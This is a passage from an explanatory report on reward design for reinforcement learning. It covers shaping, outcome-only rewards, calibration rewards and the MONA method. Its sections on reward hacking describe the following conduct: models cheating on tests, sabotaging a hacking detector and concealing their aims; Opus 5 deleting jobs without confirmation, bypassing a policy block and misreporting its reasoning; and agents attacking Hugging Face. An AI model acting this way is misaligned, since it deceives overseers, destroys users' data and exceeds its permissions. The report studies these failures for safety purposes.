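The best policy is to stand at the water and drink forever, even though the order looks sensible. An agent that stays there earns 0.3 on about nine steps out of ten and −1 on the other, or roughly 0.17 per step on average. If it instead walks nine steps to the food, eats for ten steps until it becomes thirsty, and walks nine steps back, it earns 2.7 + 10 − 9 = 3.7 over 28 steps, or roughly 0.13 per step. Even that trip is lucky, because on about six trips in ten the agent would become thirsty before it arrived and could not eat at all.

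At some point, 83% of participants rated situations in this way, but only 30% mentioned that rewards accumulate. One who did explained why rewarding a hungry agent for not being thirsty would keep it at the water, but still settled on a reward function that gave 0.5 for it and failed in the harder layout. The shaping was unnecessary, because every available algorithm could learn from the unshaped reward.

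The experiment covers one artificial task and an hour's work by people from four universities. A company's engineers have more time and can test more thoroughly, but their tasks have far more than four situations that need reward values.

#### Checking a reward before training on it

Booth and colleagues recommend defining two versions of the reward. One specifies the task and stays fixed, while the other helps a particular algorithm learn and changes with that algorithm. The designer judges every result by the fixed version. This makes overfitting visible, but it doesn't help if the fixed version is wrong.

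The trajectory alignment coefficient, which Calarina Muslimani and colleagues proposed in 2025, addresses that problem. A person ranks several examples of behaviour from best to worst, and the coefficient measures how well that ranking agrees with a ranking of the same examples by their returns under the reward function. The person must be able to tell better behaviour from worse but doesn't have to write down the true reward. Potential-based shaping does not affect the coefficient.

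A designer can check a reward by comparing how it ranks a few outcomes with how a person would rank them. For CARLA's original reward, a person would rank the successful drive first, the parked car second and the crash last, but the crash earns the second-highest reward. The two rankings agree on two of the three pairs, so Kendall's tau, a measure of rank correlation, is (2 − 1) / 3, or about 0.33, where full agreement would give 1. The check only requires adding up the reward for each of the three outcomes, so the designer can do it before training an agent.

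In one study, 11 reinforcement learning practitioners chose rewards that produced good policies more often when they could see the coefficient, but 11 people are too few to estimate how much it would help designers in general. A bad reward can also get a perfect score if the examples leave out a crash, or a layout with food and water in opposite corners. Because the coefficient compares the reward with a person's preferences, it can catch a reward that fails to encode the task but cannot predict which algorithm will learn from it quickly.

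## How outcome-only rewards go wrong

Removing every shaping term stops the learner from collecting bonuses instead of doing the task. But the remaining reward depends only on the parts of the result that the designer measured. One mild consequence was that R1-Zero mixed languages in its reasoning, because its accuracy reward was the same whether or not a person could follow that reasoning.

Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, describe the problem as a gap between two scores for an answer y to a prompt x:

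Δ(x, y) = r*(x, y) − r̃(x, y)

Here r* is what the answer is worth to the developer, and r̃ is the reward used in training. A check of the final answer gives the same r̃ to a valid proof and a fabricated one if both end in the right number. Equal rewards do harm only when the worse answer is easier to produce. In chess there is no easier way to get a checkmate than to play well, so AlphaZero could safely train on wins. Wang and colleagues therefore overstate the case when they call reward hacking an "inevitable consequence" of optimising a simplified score such as r̃.

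### Passing the tests without doing the job

Suppose a model writes a program to calculate shipping charges and earns a reward of 1 if the program passes every test. A faulty program may pass if there are too few tests. If it has a 10% chance of failing each randomly chosen test, five tests will catch it 41% of the time, 20 tests 88% of the time, and 50 tests more than 99% of the time.

More tests don't help if the model can edit the test file or read the expected answers, because it can then pass any number of them. In that case the developer has to run the tests somewhere the model can't reach.

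Hard tasks make this problem worse. If seven of eight attempts fail and the eighth passes by cheating, group-relative training reinforces the cheating as strongly as it would a single honest success. If the task is impossible, only cheating can earn a reward. Removing problems that a model never solves, as Mistral did, therefore also removes many tasks that would reinforce cheating, provided the model used for filtering didn't cheat.

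### What else a model learns when it learns to cheat

In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published an experiment on whether learning to cheat on tests changes a model's behaviour elsewhere. They gave a pretrained model knowledge of ways to cheat, either by training it on documents written for the purpose or through the prompt. They then used reinforcement learning on a selection of coding tasks from Anthropic's real training where those cheats worked, and the model learned to use them.

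As it did so, the model also began to misbehave in ways that training had never rewarded. About half the time, when asked simple questions about its goals, it reasoned about concealing its true aims. When it worked as a coding agent on the research project itself, it tried in 12% of attempts to sabotage a tool for detecting reward hacking. Ordinary safety training on chat prompts made the model behave well in chat, but it still misbehaved when working as an agent.

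Preventing the cheating, using more varied prompts in safety training, and inoculation prompting were all effective mitigations. Inoculation prompting added an instruction during training that presented cheating as acceptable. With this instruction, the model still cheated on more than 99% of tasks, but the wider misbehaviour fell by 75–90%.

The inoculation result matters for reward design because the instruction changed while the reward stayed the same. The model learned to cheat from the faulty tests, but whether the cheating spread to other behaviour depended largely on how the prompt presented it. Wang and colleagues suggest that cheating spreads because a model learns to treat its evaluator as separate from the task. This may be part of the explanation, but an inoculated model has just as much opportunity to learn to do this.

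The experiment shows that the spread can happen under real training conditions but does not measure how often it happens. MacDiarmid and colleagues gave the model knowledge of cheats and chose tasks where those cheats would work, and both choices made cheating more likely than in an ordinary training run.

### How often current models cheat

METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of software tasks in June 2026. METR counts a model as cheating if it exploits bugs in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. It detected cheating at a higher rate in Sol than in any public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

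METR was trying to measure Sol's time horizon, the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. The estimate depended on how METR counted the cheating:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

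METR doesn't consider any of the three a robust measurement. A training program that checks only whether the tests pass would treat the attempts as in the last row and reinforce them.

Anthropic measures how often its models cheat on coding problems that have no honest solution. The rates below come from two summaries of its system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models. *Reward Hacking* gives the figures for Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, and All Things How, a technology site, gives those for Opus 4.7.

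| Model | Cheated without a special instruction | Cheated when told not to |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 45.0% | 37.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 45% | 12.5% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 37.5% | 20.0% |

Every rate is a multiple of 2.5%, so each may come from as few as 40 attempts. With samples that small, the difference between 45% and 37.5% could easily be chance, but the fall from 45% to 12.5% would be hard to explain by chance. An instruction doesn't always help. On impossible tasks that involved using a computer's graphical interface, the same kind of instruction lowered Mythos Preview's rate from 13.3% to 3.8%, but Opus 4.6's rate rose from 24.0% to 31.6%.

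These rates come from impossible tasks, where honest work cannot succeed, so they don't apply to everyday use. Evidence from more ordinary conditions is less precise. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports that a review of about 1.5 million training episodes found some instances of the model editing or deleting tests to pass, but it gives no count. R&D World quotes a similar admission in OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6, of "instances of the model cheating on tasks and fabricating research results".

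Neither company publishes its full reward, so this evidence does not show that rewarding results alone caused the cheating. A shaped reward that includes the same tests, such as KAT-Coder-V2.5's, can have the same weakness.

Developers usually fix this by improving the check. The strongest evidence for this approach comes from MacDiarmid's experiment, where preventing the cheating also prevented the wider misbehaviour. A developer could instead penalise the model whenever a monitor detects cheating, but the model can then get more reward by hiding it. METR credits OpenAI for not training against the model's written reasoning, since such training would pressure the model to conceal its intentions. Sol's cheating was fairly overt, which made it easier to catch.

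### Costs that the reward leaves out

A check can be accurate and still cover only part of what the owner cares about. Suppose an agent receives a reward of 1 for getting a failed computing job to run again. It succeeds 80% of the time if it asks the owner before deleting anything, and 95% of the time if it deletes whatever is in the way, so training favours deletion. Suppose also that one in 50 of the attempts that delete without asking destroys data worth as much as 100 completed jobs. That is an average loss of two jobs per attempt, so the true value of deleting without asking is 0.95 − 2 = −1.05 per attempt.

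Anthropic describes a similar case from a simulated test of Opus 5. The model had been reminded that any deletion required explicit confirmation in the current turn, but it decided that the user's earlier request to "clean up the batch" was enough and deleted 120 jobs. In monitored internal use, Anthropic found attempts to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions in fewer than one completion in 10,000. These attempts were aimed at finishing the user's task rather than at any separate goal. Training that taught the model to value finishing tasks too highly would explain this behaviour, but other kinds of training could also produce it.

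METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that the OpenAI agents that attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026 seemed to do so mainly to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked. The investigation did not cover earlier incidents from training. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants future inquiries to ask whether misbehaviour can be traced to particular reinforcement learning runs. The incident therefore does not prove that outcome rewards caused the attack.

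When a drawback is frequent and easy to measure, such as electricity use or waiting time, the designer can fix the problem by including it in the reward, weighted by how much it matters. Rare disasters need a different fix, because they seldom occur in training. If a method causes a disaster once in 10,000 attempts, a group of eight attempts contains one about 0.08% of the time, and the other groups provide no training signal against the method. The designer could instead penalise every deletion, but that penalty is a shaping term and would also discourage deletions that the owner wants.

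The usual fix for rare and serious harm is therefore a limit outside the reward, like the hand-set thresholds on the learned cruise control that Tang and colleagues describe. Such limits work only if the system cannot get past them, and the evidence on this from language models consists of individual cases. In one, an early version of Opus 5 tried to reach the web from a restricted environment and failed because the environment lacked the weakness the model was trying to exploit. In another, a policy block stopped the model from deleting rows from a production table, and the model worked around the block without asking.

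### Guessing pays

With a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, a model that is 20% sure of an answer earns 0.2 on average by guessing and 0 by writing "I don't know". Training therefore favours guessing, however small the chance of being right, and does not reward the model for saying that it is guessing.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, have the model state a confidence q between 0 and 1 along with its answer. The reward is

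R = c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The subtracted term is the *Brier score*, a standard measure of the accuracy of forecasts. If the answer has a probability p of being right, the average reward works out to

p² − (q − p)²

The second term disappears when q equals p, so honesty about confidence earns the most. For the model that is 20% sure:

- Stating 20% earns 0.2² = 0.04.
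- Claiming certainty earns 0.04 − 0.8² = −0.6.

A model that honestly reports its chance p of being right earns p² on average. Because p² rises with p, the reward favors choosing the answer most likely to be right as well as reporting confidence honestly. Damani and colleagues prove both properties.

The second property depends on the weight and the scoring rule. If the designer doubles the weight of the Brier score, an honest 20% guess earns 0.2 − 2 × 0.16 = −0.12 on average. A deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of zero earns 0, so the model does better by answering wrongly on purpose. Any weight above 1 creates this incentive when an answer is uncertain enough. Damani and colleagues warn that the logarithmic score, also commonly used to measure forecasts, has the same defect. With that score, an honest 20% guess would earn about −0.3 on average.

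Even the correct version does not teach a model to abstain. A guess with honestly stated 20% confidence earns 0.04 on average, still more than the 0 for "I don't know". If users need the model to abstain, the reward has to penalize wrong answers regardless of stated confidence. With +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining, guessing beats abstaining on average only above 50% confidence. AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge, scores models this way. On it, Opus 5's accuracy was 11% higher than that of its predecessor, Opus 4.8, but its rate of wrong answers was also 6% higher, which accuracy alone would not have shown.

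#### The 2025 experiments

Damani and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions that require combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one of the two paragraphs from a third of the questions and both from another third, so that the model often lacked the information it needed. They tested it on new questions of the same kind and on six other datasets.

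*Calibration error* is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy when answers are sorted into ten confidence bands. If a model gives every answer with 90% confidence and 60% of the answers are right, its calibration error is 0.30.

| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA calibration error | Accuracy on other tests | Calibration error on other tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
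| Reward for correctness | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Reward for correctness, with a separate model to estimate confidence | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| Reward for correctness and confidence | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

On HotpotQA, the confidence term barely reduced accuracy and nearly eliminated calibration error. On mathematics, it lowered calibration error from 0.26 to 0.10.

On HotpotQA, the model trained for correctness alone was right 63% of the time and had a calibration error of 0.37, the same error it would have had if it had claimed certainty about every answer. Its stated confidence was also no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. Training had reduced the error from 0.53, probably because accuracy rose while the model remained overconfident. On the other tests, training made calibration worse, which is the effect Damani and colleagues attribute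 to ordinary reinforcement learning.

The third row of the table weakens the case for changing the reward. Adding a separate model to estimate confidence brought most of the improvement without changing the first model's training, although it requires running two large models. The results also come from one small model, with a single figure for each method. Later work still builds on the idea. *RL-ARC* (2026) uses the same combination of correctness and squared error, and *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty* (2026) compares a reward based on squared error alone with one that uses a different measure of uncertainty.

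#### Shaping or a better measure?

The confidence term is shaping in the strict sense. Under the behavioural usage, whether it counts as shaping depends on how the stated confidence is used. A doctor who reads "20%" beside a diagnosis will order another test, so the accuracy of that figure is part of the result she wants. If the developer deletes the confidence before anyone sees it, and trains on it only in the hope that thinking about doubt will improve the answers, the term rewards a means rather than the result. In most uses where a person acts on the answer, the term makes the reward a better measure of the outcome, and the experiments are good evidence that adding it works at small scale.

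### Right answers from wrong reasoning

A check of only the final answer can't distinguish a sound method from a lucky guess. On a multiple-choice question with four options, about two of eight blind guesses will be right. Group-relative training then gives each of those two responses an advantage of +1.73, which applies to everything written before the answer, including any invented explanation.

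Pure luck does less damage than this suggests. The two right guesses get 1.73 each and the six wrong ones get −0.58 each, so the total reward equals the total penalty. If the invented explanations have nothing to do with which guesses are right, their rewards and penalties cancel out over many questions. Training has a lasting effect when a faulty method, such as recalling the usual answer to a puzzle that looks familiar, is right more often than the alternatives.

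Anthropic found this kind of reasoning in Opus 5's training. When asked about folding a cube, the model wrote in its private reasoning that the typical answer to this problem was B and chose it without working anything out. Its reply then described an analysis of the cube's edges that it had never done. Anthropic says the clearest concerning pattern in its review of the training data was confident answers that the reasoning could not support, most of them in mathematics. In monitored use within the company, less than 0.01% of completions seriously misrepresented the computation behind the answer.

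DeepMind's 2022 study of grade-school mathematics found that 14.0% of the best earlier system's solutions with correct final answers contained faulty reasoning. DeepMind reduced this to 3.4% with methods that included feedback on individual reasoning steps. Current models are far better at such problems, so neither percentage is a good estimate for them.

The easiest repair to try first is a better check. Blind guesses rarely succeed on questions without answer options. Developers can also require the model to solve several versions of a problem with different numbers. If its results on them are independent, a shortcut that works half the time gets four versions right only 6% of the time, while a method that is 95% reliable does so 81% of the time. But stricter checks make successes rarer, so there are again groups in which every attempt fails. The shaping alternative is to reward sound steps,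 which the DeepMind results support for short problems that people can check.

### Comparison with the faults of shaped rewards

Shaping terms are usually added to an outcome reward, so a shaped reward normally inherits that reward's faults. The table lists these faults beside those that come from the shaping itself.

| Fault | Outcome-only reward | Shaped reward | How a developer can find it |
|---|---|---|---|
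| The check can be fooled | Yes | Yes, if it uses the same check | Hidden tests; reading what the system did |
| A cost is missing | Yes | Yes, unless a term covers it | Logs of actions, though rare harms may not appear |
| Results have the wrong weights | Only if the reward combines several results | Yes | Comparing the returns of a few outcomes before training |
| Guessing pays | Yes, if wrong answers cost no more than abstaining | Yes, unless a term corrects it | Comparing stated confidence with accuracy |
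| Right answers reinforce wrong reasoning | Yes | Less, if a term accurately rewards sound steps | Reviewing the reasoning |
| An added term changes the best policy or replaces the task | No | Yes, unless its form or size prevents it | Scoring the system on the outcome alone |
| The reward suits only one learning algorithm | Yes, if other algorithms rarely succeed | Yes, and tuning by trial and error makes it more likely | Training with a second algorithm |

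Only the fault in the next-to-last row is unique to shaping. None of the faults in the table is unique to outcome-only rewards, but guessing and wrong reasoning result most directly from them, because correcting either requires a reward that depends on more than whether the answer is right.

The faults differ more in how easy they are to detect. A developer can detect a harmful length penalty or format bonus by measuring accuracy separately. When a model passes its tests without solving the task, the outcome score rises along with the reward, so the run looks successful. To detect this, the developer has to read the model's attempts or run a second check kept out of training.

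Reading training transcripts in full is slow. For Opus 5, Claude models read about 400 of them, and a person examined the noteworthy claims. A behaviour that occurs in one episode out of 10,000 would appear in a random sample of 400 only about 4% of the time. To find rarer behaviour, Anthropic relied on another Claude model, Opus 4.8, to summarise the 1.5 million episodes.

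## How much shaping is acceptable

Shaped rewards and outcome-only rewards both have faults, so choosing a rule about shaping means accepting some faults to avoid others. Researchers and developers have defended five rules, ranging from rewarding only results to permanently rewarding a system's methods. One of the five applies only to the text in which a language model reasons.

### Reward results and nothing else

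Sutton and Barto write that a reward should tell the agent "what you want achieved, not how you want it achieved", in a passage that Booth and colleagues quote. Knox and colleagues quote similar advice from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook on artificial intelligence, which is to measure what one wants to happen and not "how one thinks the agent should behave". With the reasons that Knox and colleagues add, the argument has four premises:

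1. Training favours whatever earns the most reward, including behaviour the designer did not foresee.
2. A designer can usually recognise success more reliably than she can list the behaviour that leads to it in every situation.
3. A reward for a particular behaviour therefore keeps encouraging it where it is a mistake.
4. Designers can instead put their know-how into the starting policy or the first value estimates, which experience can correct.

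The reward should therefore measure only results.

In the lecture slides *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, Knox illustrates this with a robot that has to reach a goal as fast as possible. A reward of −1 per move makes the return equal to minus the travel time, so the best policy is the fastest one. A reward of +1 for each move towards the goal has the same flaw as the circling bicycle's reward, because the robot can earn more by never arriving. A reward of 0 for moves towards the goal and −1 for all others removes that loophole, but it works only while the designer is right about which moves lead to the goal. If the warehouse owner moves the charging dock to another corner and nobody updates this reward, the robot will still learn to go to the old corner.

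The rule is hard to follow when a system almost never succeeds. Booth and colleagues add that Sutton and Barto disregard it themselves in Dyna-Q+, a learning algorithm that also practises on its own model of the world. Dyna-Q+ replaces the reward r with r + κ√τ, where κ is a small constant and τ is the number of steps since the agent last tried the action. With κ = 0.01, an action untried for 2,500 steps earns an extra 0.5. This bonus counts as shaping under the behavioural usage because exploration isn't the goal in itself. But it contains no advice about how to do the task, so it can't pass on a designer's mistaken beliefs about how to do it.

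Defenders of the rule can reply that pretraining now supplies much of the know-how that designers used to put into rewards. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, for example, solved 15.6% of its competition problems before reinforcement learning began. This argument is weaker in robotics, where Tsao and colleagues' arm started from a pretrained policy but improved on two of its three tasks only after they added shaping.

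*Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) applies the same outlook to general-purpose agents. Silver and Sutton want agents to learn from grounded rewards, which come from the consequences of their actions, rather than from experts who judge the actions in advance. For example, a reward for a cake recipe is grounded if it comes from someone who ate the cake and said whether it was tasty, rather than from an expert who scored the recipe. They argue that judging in advance usually limits performance, because the agent can't discover strategies the judge doesn't appreciate. Their example of going beyond human knowledge is DeepMind's AlphaProof, which began with about 100,000 formal proofs created by people and generated a hundred million more by working with a formal proving system.

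Most goals can't be checked automatically the way a proof can. For a user who wants to get fitter, Silver and Sutton suggest a reward that combines heart rate, sleep and steps taken. Few people want steps for their own sake, so rewarding them rewards a means to fitness. Silver and Sutton would adjust the combination over time based on the user's reported satisfaction, and they accept that the signals could be seen as an intermediate reward in the service of that satisfaction. Their proposal therefore allows something close to what Sutton's earlier textbook warns against, provided that feedback on results can correct it.

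### State the true reward separately

Knox and colleagues also prefer unshaped rewards, but they set conditions under which a designer may add shaping:

1. The reward defines the problem, while shaping is part of one attempt to solve it.
2. A single function that does both jobs hides what the designer wants.
3. Shaping can speed up learning and lower the best achievable performance at the same time, so faster learning is not evidence that it is harmless.
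4. Some forms of shaping have a proof that they leave the best policies unchanged, and most forms do not.

A designer should therefore write the true reward first, add any shaping as a separate function, and report the return under each. She should also use a method that guarantees her shaping is safe or give a persuasive argument that it is. Shaping is safe in this sense if it won't harm learning, typically because the best policy stays the same. Knox counts shaping as unsafe if the designer has made no effort to establish that it is safe.

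The warehouse aisle bonus shows why both returns matter. When training moves the robot to the direct route, a designer who plots only the shaped return sees an improvement. If she also plots the unshaped return, she can see that the robot is collecting the bonus while serving the owner less well. If neither return rises, the robot isn't learning, and the cause is something other than the bonus.

Keeping the shaping function separate from the true reward also clarifies when trial and error is legitimate. Knox and colleagues see no problem with tuning the shaping function by watching what the system learns. They would change the true reward only when those observations change the designer's understanding of the task, not because a different reward trains better.

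Critics can object that nobody knows how to write the true reward for driving or for a helpful essay. A stated reward can also be wrong. The reward in Knox's slides is 10 for a completed drive, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash, which ranks the three outcomes correctly. But a car that crashes on one drive in ten earns 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4 on average, more than a parked car earns. And when a model cheats on its tests, both returns rise.

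These objections to relying on the stated reward don't apply to reporting it. A developer who can't write a complete objective can still publish accuracy, user ratings and each shaping term as separate figures. DeepSeek came close to this when it trained a model with and without its language-consistency reward and reported slightly lower coding scores with the reward. Readers could then decide whether readable reasoning was worth the lower scores.

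The demand for a guarantee is much harder to meet, as Mistral's Magistral shows. Its reward weights ensure that a correct answer in the required format always outscores a wrong one, which looks like the persuasive argument that Knox and colleagues ask for. But training maximises average reward, so a policy that is right less often can still score higher. If a long answer loses the full length penalty of 0.1 and a correct answer earns 0.9, shortening the answer raises the average reward whenever it lowers the chance of being right by less than 11 percentage points.

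### Shape early, then stop

A designer can also fade the shaping out, or *anneal* it, by lowering its weight to zero during training. The argument for annealing is short:

1. A system needs guidance most when it rarely succeeds, which is usually early in training.
2. A term with a weight of zero can't affect which policy is best.
3. Training can continue on the true reward after the weight reaches zero.
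4. That further training corrects whatever the shaping distorted.

By one argument, almost any shaping is acceptable if it is temporary. Knox and colleagues make this argument for their gradually rising collision penalty, writing that the shaping is temporary "and therefore policy invariance is achieved once shaping ends". Knox's slides also list annealing among the safe methods.

The claim is true of the reward, because annealing restores the original ranking of policies, but it may be false of the trained system, because training can stop before it finds the best policy. Suppose a model has two methods for a type of problem, one right 60% of the time and the other 70%. Early shaping favoured the weaker method, and by the time the shaping weight reaches zero, the model uses the better one in only one attempt out of 1,000. Only 0.8% of groups of eight attempts then include the better method,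 and the other groups give no evidence that it is better.

The mathematics of a simple policy-gradient method, which adjusts the probabilities of actions directly, leads to the same result. If p is the probability of choosing the better method, the average push towards it is proportional to

p(1 − p) × (0.70 − 0.60)

At p = 0.5 this is 0.025, and at p = 0.001 it is about 0.0001, or 250 times weaker. With unlimited training the policy would still learn the better method, but in a run of ordinary length it may keep the habit.

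Annealing is safer for shaping that tolerates a visible harm than for shaping that stops the system from trying alternatives. A car trained with a small collision penalty will keep colliding as the penalty rises, so it receives the larger penalty and training pushes against the habit. If it crashes on one trip in 20 and the penalty reaches 500, it loses 25 per trip on average. A model that never tries a better method also loses reward, but its habit is much harder to correct because nothing in its experience shows the loss.

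Developers often shape a hard task because they expect training on the true reward alone to get stuck. That assumes early experience affects where training ends, and if it does, bad habits learned from shaping can persist after annealing, just as useful skills do. Annealing can guarantee that no bad habits remain only where training on the true reward alone would eventually have reached the best policy. In those cases, shaping saves time but isn't necessary.

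Evidence from language models doesn't settle how long such habits last. Moonshot reduced the weights on Kimi K2.5's two bonuses for parallel work to zero, and *Kimi K2.5* reports that accuracy and parallelism both rose gradually during training. The model may have kept delegating because delegation worked, because the limit on critical steps still favoured it, or because the model had stopped trying to work alone. Wu and colleagues used a staged reward for trip planning that rewarded only success in its last stage, yet their largest model finished 3.9 points behind the one trained on success from the start. That gap could be due to chance, or to the staged model spending less time on the final reward.

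A developer can test for lasting habits by training two systems on the same final reward until neither improves, one with annealed shaping and one without. If they still behave differently, the shaping has had a lasting effect, and comparing their true returns shows whether it helped. This test takes a lot of compute, and it fails if the unshaped system never learns the task. A check that takes less compute is to force the shaped system to use a method it neglects on a sample of tasks and measure how well that method works.

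### Reward the method for safety's sake

The positions so far treat a reward for method as a learning aid that may damage the result. In Ought's *The spectrum* (2022), Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun of the research organisation Ought argue that such rewards can make a system safer. Ought defines process-based systems as ones built from steps that people can understand, with direct supervision of the reasoning. According to *Thoughts on process based supervision*, the writer Holden Karnofsky, who also promoted the idea, credited it mainly to the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. Stuhlmüller and Byun's argument is:

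1. For many important tasks, such as forecasting the effects of a policy over decades, results arrive too late to train on.
2. Where a measure of results exists, it doesn't fully distinguish things that are good from things that only seem good.
3. A capable enough system will raise the measure by compromising sensors or institutions if that is easier than doing the work.
4. If people understand each part of a system and judge it by how well it does its own job, training needs no measure of the final result, so the system has none to game.

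Their everyday example is deciding whether to take iron supplements. To decide, a person can clarify the question, search for studies, discard those that are irrelevant or badly designed, and combine the rest. A supervisor can judge each step without waiting to see whether the supplements help.

Stuhlmüller and Byun concede the main practical objection, which is that end-to-end training could "almost always do better", at least on any single measure. They also write that it had displaced more structured systems in vision and language. They hoped that good results from process-based feedback, or new laws, might change this. Since then, developers of reasoning models have largely rewarded correct final answers instead.

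#### How MONA works

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, turned the idea into a training method at Google DeepMind. The name stands for myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a step gets credit for its own reward and for the rewards that follow. MONA drops the later rewards and trains each step on

r(s, a) = r_I(s, a) + r_A(s, a)

where r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is an overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later. The overseer has to make this estimate without seeing what the action leads to.

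MONA targets cheating that takes several steps. Suppose an agent writes tests and then a program, and earns reward for valid tests and for passing them. Easy and thorough tests are equally valid and earn 0.9 each. The program passes all the easy tests, for 1.0, but only 60% of the thorough ones, for 0.6. Ordinary training favours easy tests because they lead to a total of 1.9, compared with 1.5 for thorough ones. MONA leaves the later reward for passing out of the test-writing step, so both sets earn 0.9 and the agent has no reason to make the tests easy. If the overseer also approves of thoroughness, the thorough tests earn more.

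Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary training on three tasks, using the same rewards for both. The first two tasks used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small language model, and the third used a simple grid.

| Task | How to cheat | Ordinary training | MONA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write tests, then a program that passes them | Write valid tests that are too easy | Higher measured reward, worse on hidden tests | Lower measured reward, better on hidden tests |
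| Remove the nationality from a loan application, then decide from the new text | Hint at the nationality in the new text | Scored higher than is possible without the nationality | Scored about the best possible without it |
| Push one box into a hole watched by a camera | Block the camera and push in both boxes | Blocked the camera | Pushed in one box |

In the loan task, the correct decision matched the applicant's nationality every time but matched the sign of the applicant's cash flow only 70% of the time. After ordinary training, the model described the same finances more harshly for an English applicant than for a Welsh one, then decided according to the tone. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality, but the penalty seems to have mattered little. In one experiment the researchers accidentally reversed its sign, and the model still hinted at nationality without naming it. The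 more likely cause is the reward for the final decision, which MONA keeps from influencing the rewrite.

These settings are deliberately simple. The language-model tasks had two steps each, and in the coding task the researchers told the model it was a bad programmer, to leave room for improvement. The results show that the method can remove a known incentive to cheat, but they don't show that it would work on a commercial coding agent.

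#### What MONA gives up

AlphaGo's 37th move in its second game against Lee Sedol looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues say that such a move would be difficult or impossible to learn with MONA, because no overseer would have approved of it in advance. Silver and Sutton object to this limit on what an agent can learn.

Farquhar and colleagues reply that an overseer can often judge a plan without being able to produce it, so a system trained this way could still exceed human performance. The overseer could also consult a research team or a prediction market. Where the measure of success is faulty, some of the performance MONA gives up is not real, as the hidden tests showed. A developer with a reliable check, such as a program that verifies formal proofs, has much less to gain from MONA.

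The approval also has to stay independent of results. In a version of the loan task where approval depended on the decision a fixed copy of the model reached from the rewritten text, the hints about nationality came back. The same rule excludes some popular process rewards, including step labels based on the results of completing a partial solution many times. MONA's approval therefore conflicts directly with Silver and Sutton's grounded rewards, which depend on observed consequences.

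Good approval is also hard to build. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, reports from the original project's data that a neural network trained in the ordinary way blocked the camera in 91.5% of attempts. With MONA and perfect approval, it never blocked the camera and completed the task properly 99.9% of the time. Heath then replaced the perfect approval with a learned estimate. The best run with a learned estimate also showed no cheating, but it completed the task properly only 11.9% of the time. Heath attributes the low rate to short training, at most 3,072 steps compared with about a million in the original. A system that mostly fails at a task has little chance to cheat at it, so this result is weak evidence that learned approval is safe. Given the short training, it is also weak evidence that learned approval can't work.

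MONA doesn't prevent cheating within a single step. An agent can still write a program that looks up the expected test outputs, or mislead the overseer about one action. Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the systems of early 2025, because those systems could do only limited harm, and recommended improving monitoring first. That reason has been weaker since OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, although nobody has shown that MONA would have prevented the attack.

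#### Why this differs from shaping for speed

Farquhar and colleagues call the approval term in their method, MONA, "a kind of reward shaping", but it has a different purpose from bonuses that speed up learning. Those bonuses are meant to produce the same final policy sooner, so a change in the best policy is a fault, and they can be removed once the system has learned. MONA is meant to change which policy training favours, so that plans the overseer can't follow are no longer rewarded. The approval has to stay throughout training, and measured reward may be lower even when the method works.

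OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* suggested that if its findings held outside mathematics, rewarding steps could be "both more performant and more aligned" than rewarding outcomes. But better scores from process rewards don't show that a system is safer, because a step scorer trained on outcomes can improve accuracy while keeping every incentive that MONA removes.

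### Leave the reasoning out of the reward

The last position concerns the text that a reasoning model writes before its answer. OpenAI stated in September 2026 that its automated graders do not see this text. The case for the practice is:

1. A model's reasoning can reveal faults that its answer hides, as when Claude Opus 5 privately chose a typical answer and then described an analysis it had never done.
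2. Reasoning that a developer rewards or penalises may become less informative about how the model reached its answer.
3. Graders can judge most tasks from the answer alone.

Graders should therefore see only the answer. The reward still affects the reasoning, because group-relative training reinforces every token of a successful attempt.

Other developers reward the reasoning. DeepSeek and Mistral both used language rewards, and DeepSeek's safety model also scored R1's reasoning. The best defence of the language rewards is that unreadable reasoning isn't informative either. Training first on readable examples may not be enough to keep the reasoning readable, since DeepSeek's smaller test model had learned from R1's outputs and still drifted without the reward.

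Silver and Sutton's essay suggests that this conflict could grow. They think it "highly unlikely" that human language is the best medium for a machine's reasoning, and expect systems to find more efficient ones through experience. If they are right, rewarding readable language will reduce performance by more as models improve, and training without that reward will make the reasoning harder to follow.

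Rewarding the form of a model's reasoning probably carries different risks from rewarding its content. DeepSeek's language reward counts words, so a model earns the same reward whether its reasoning admits to a guess or conceals one. A judge that penalizes unwelcome content gives the model a reason to leave that content out. This suggests that counting words is safer, but neither DeepSeek nor Mistral has reported testing whether its language reward made the reasoning less informative.

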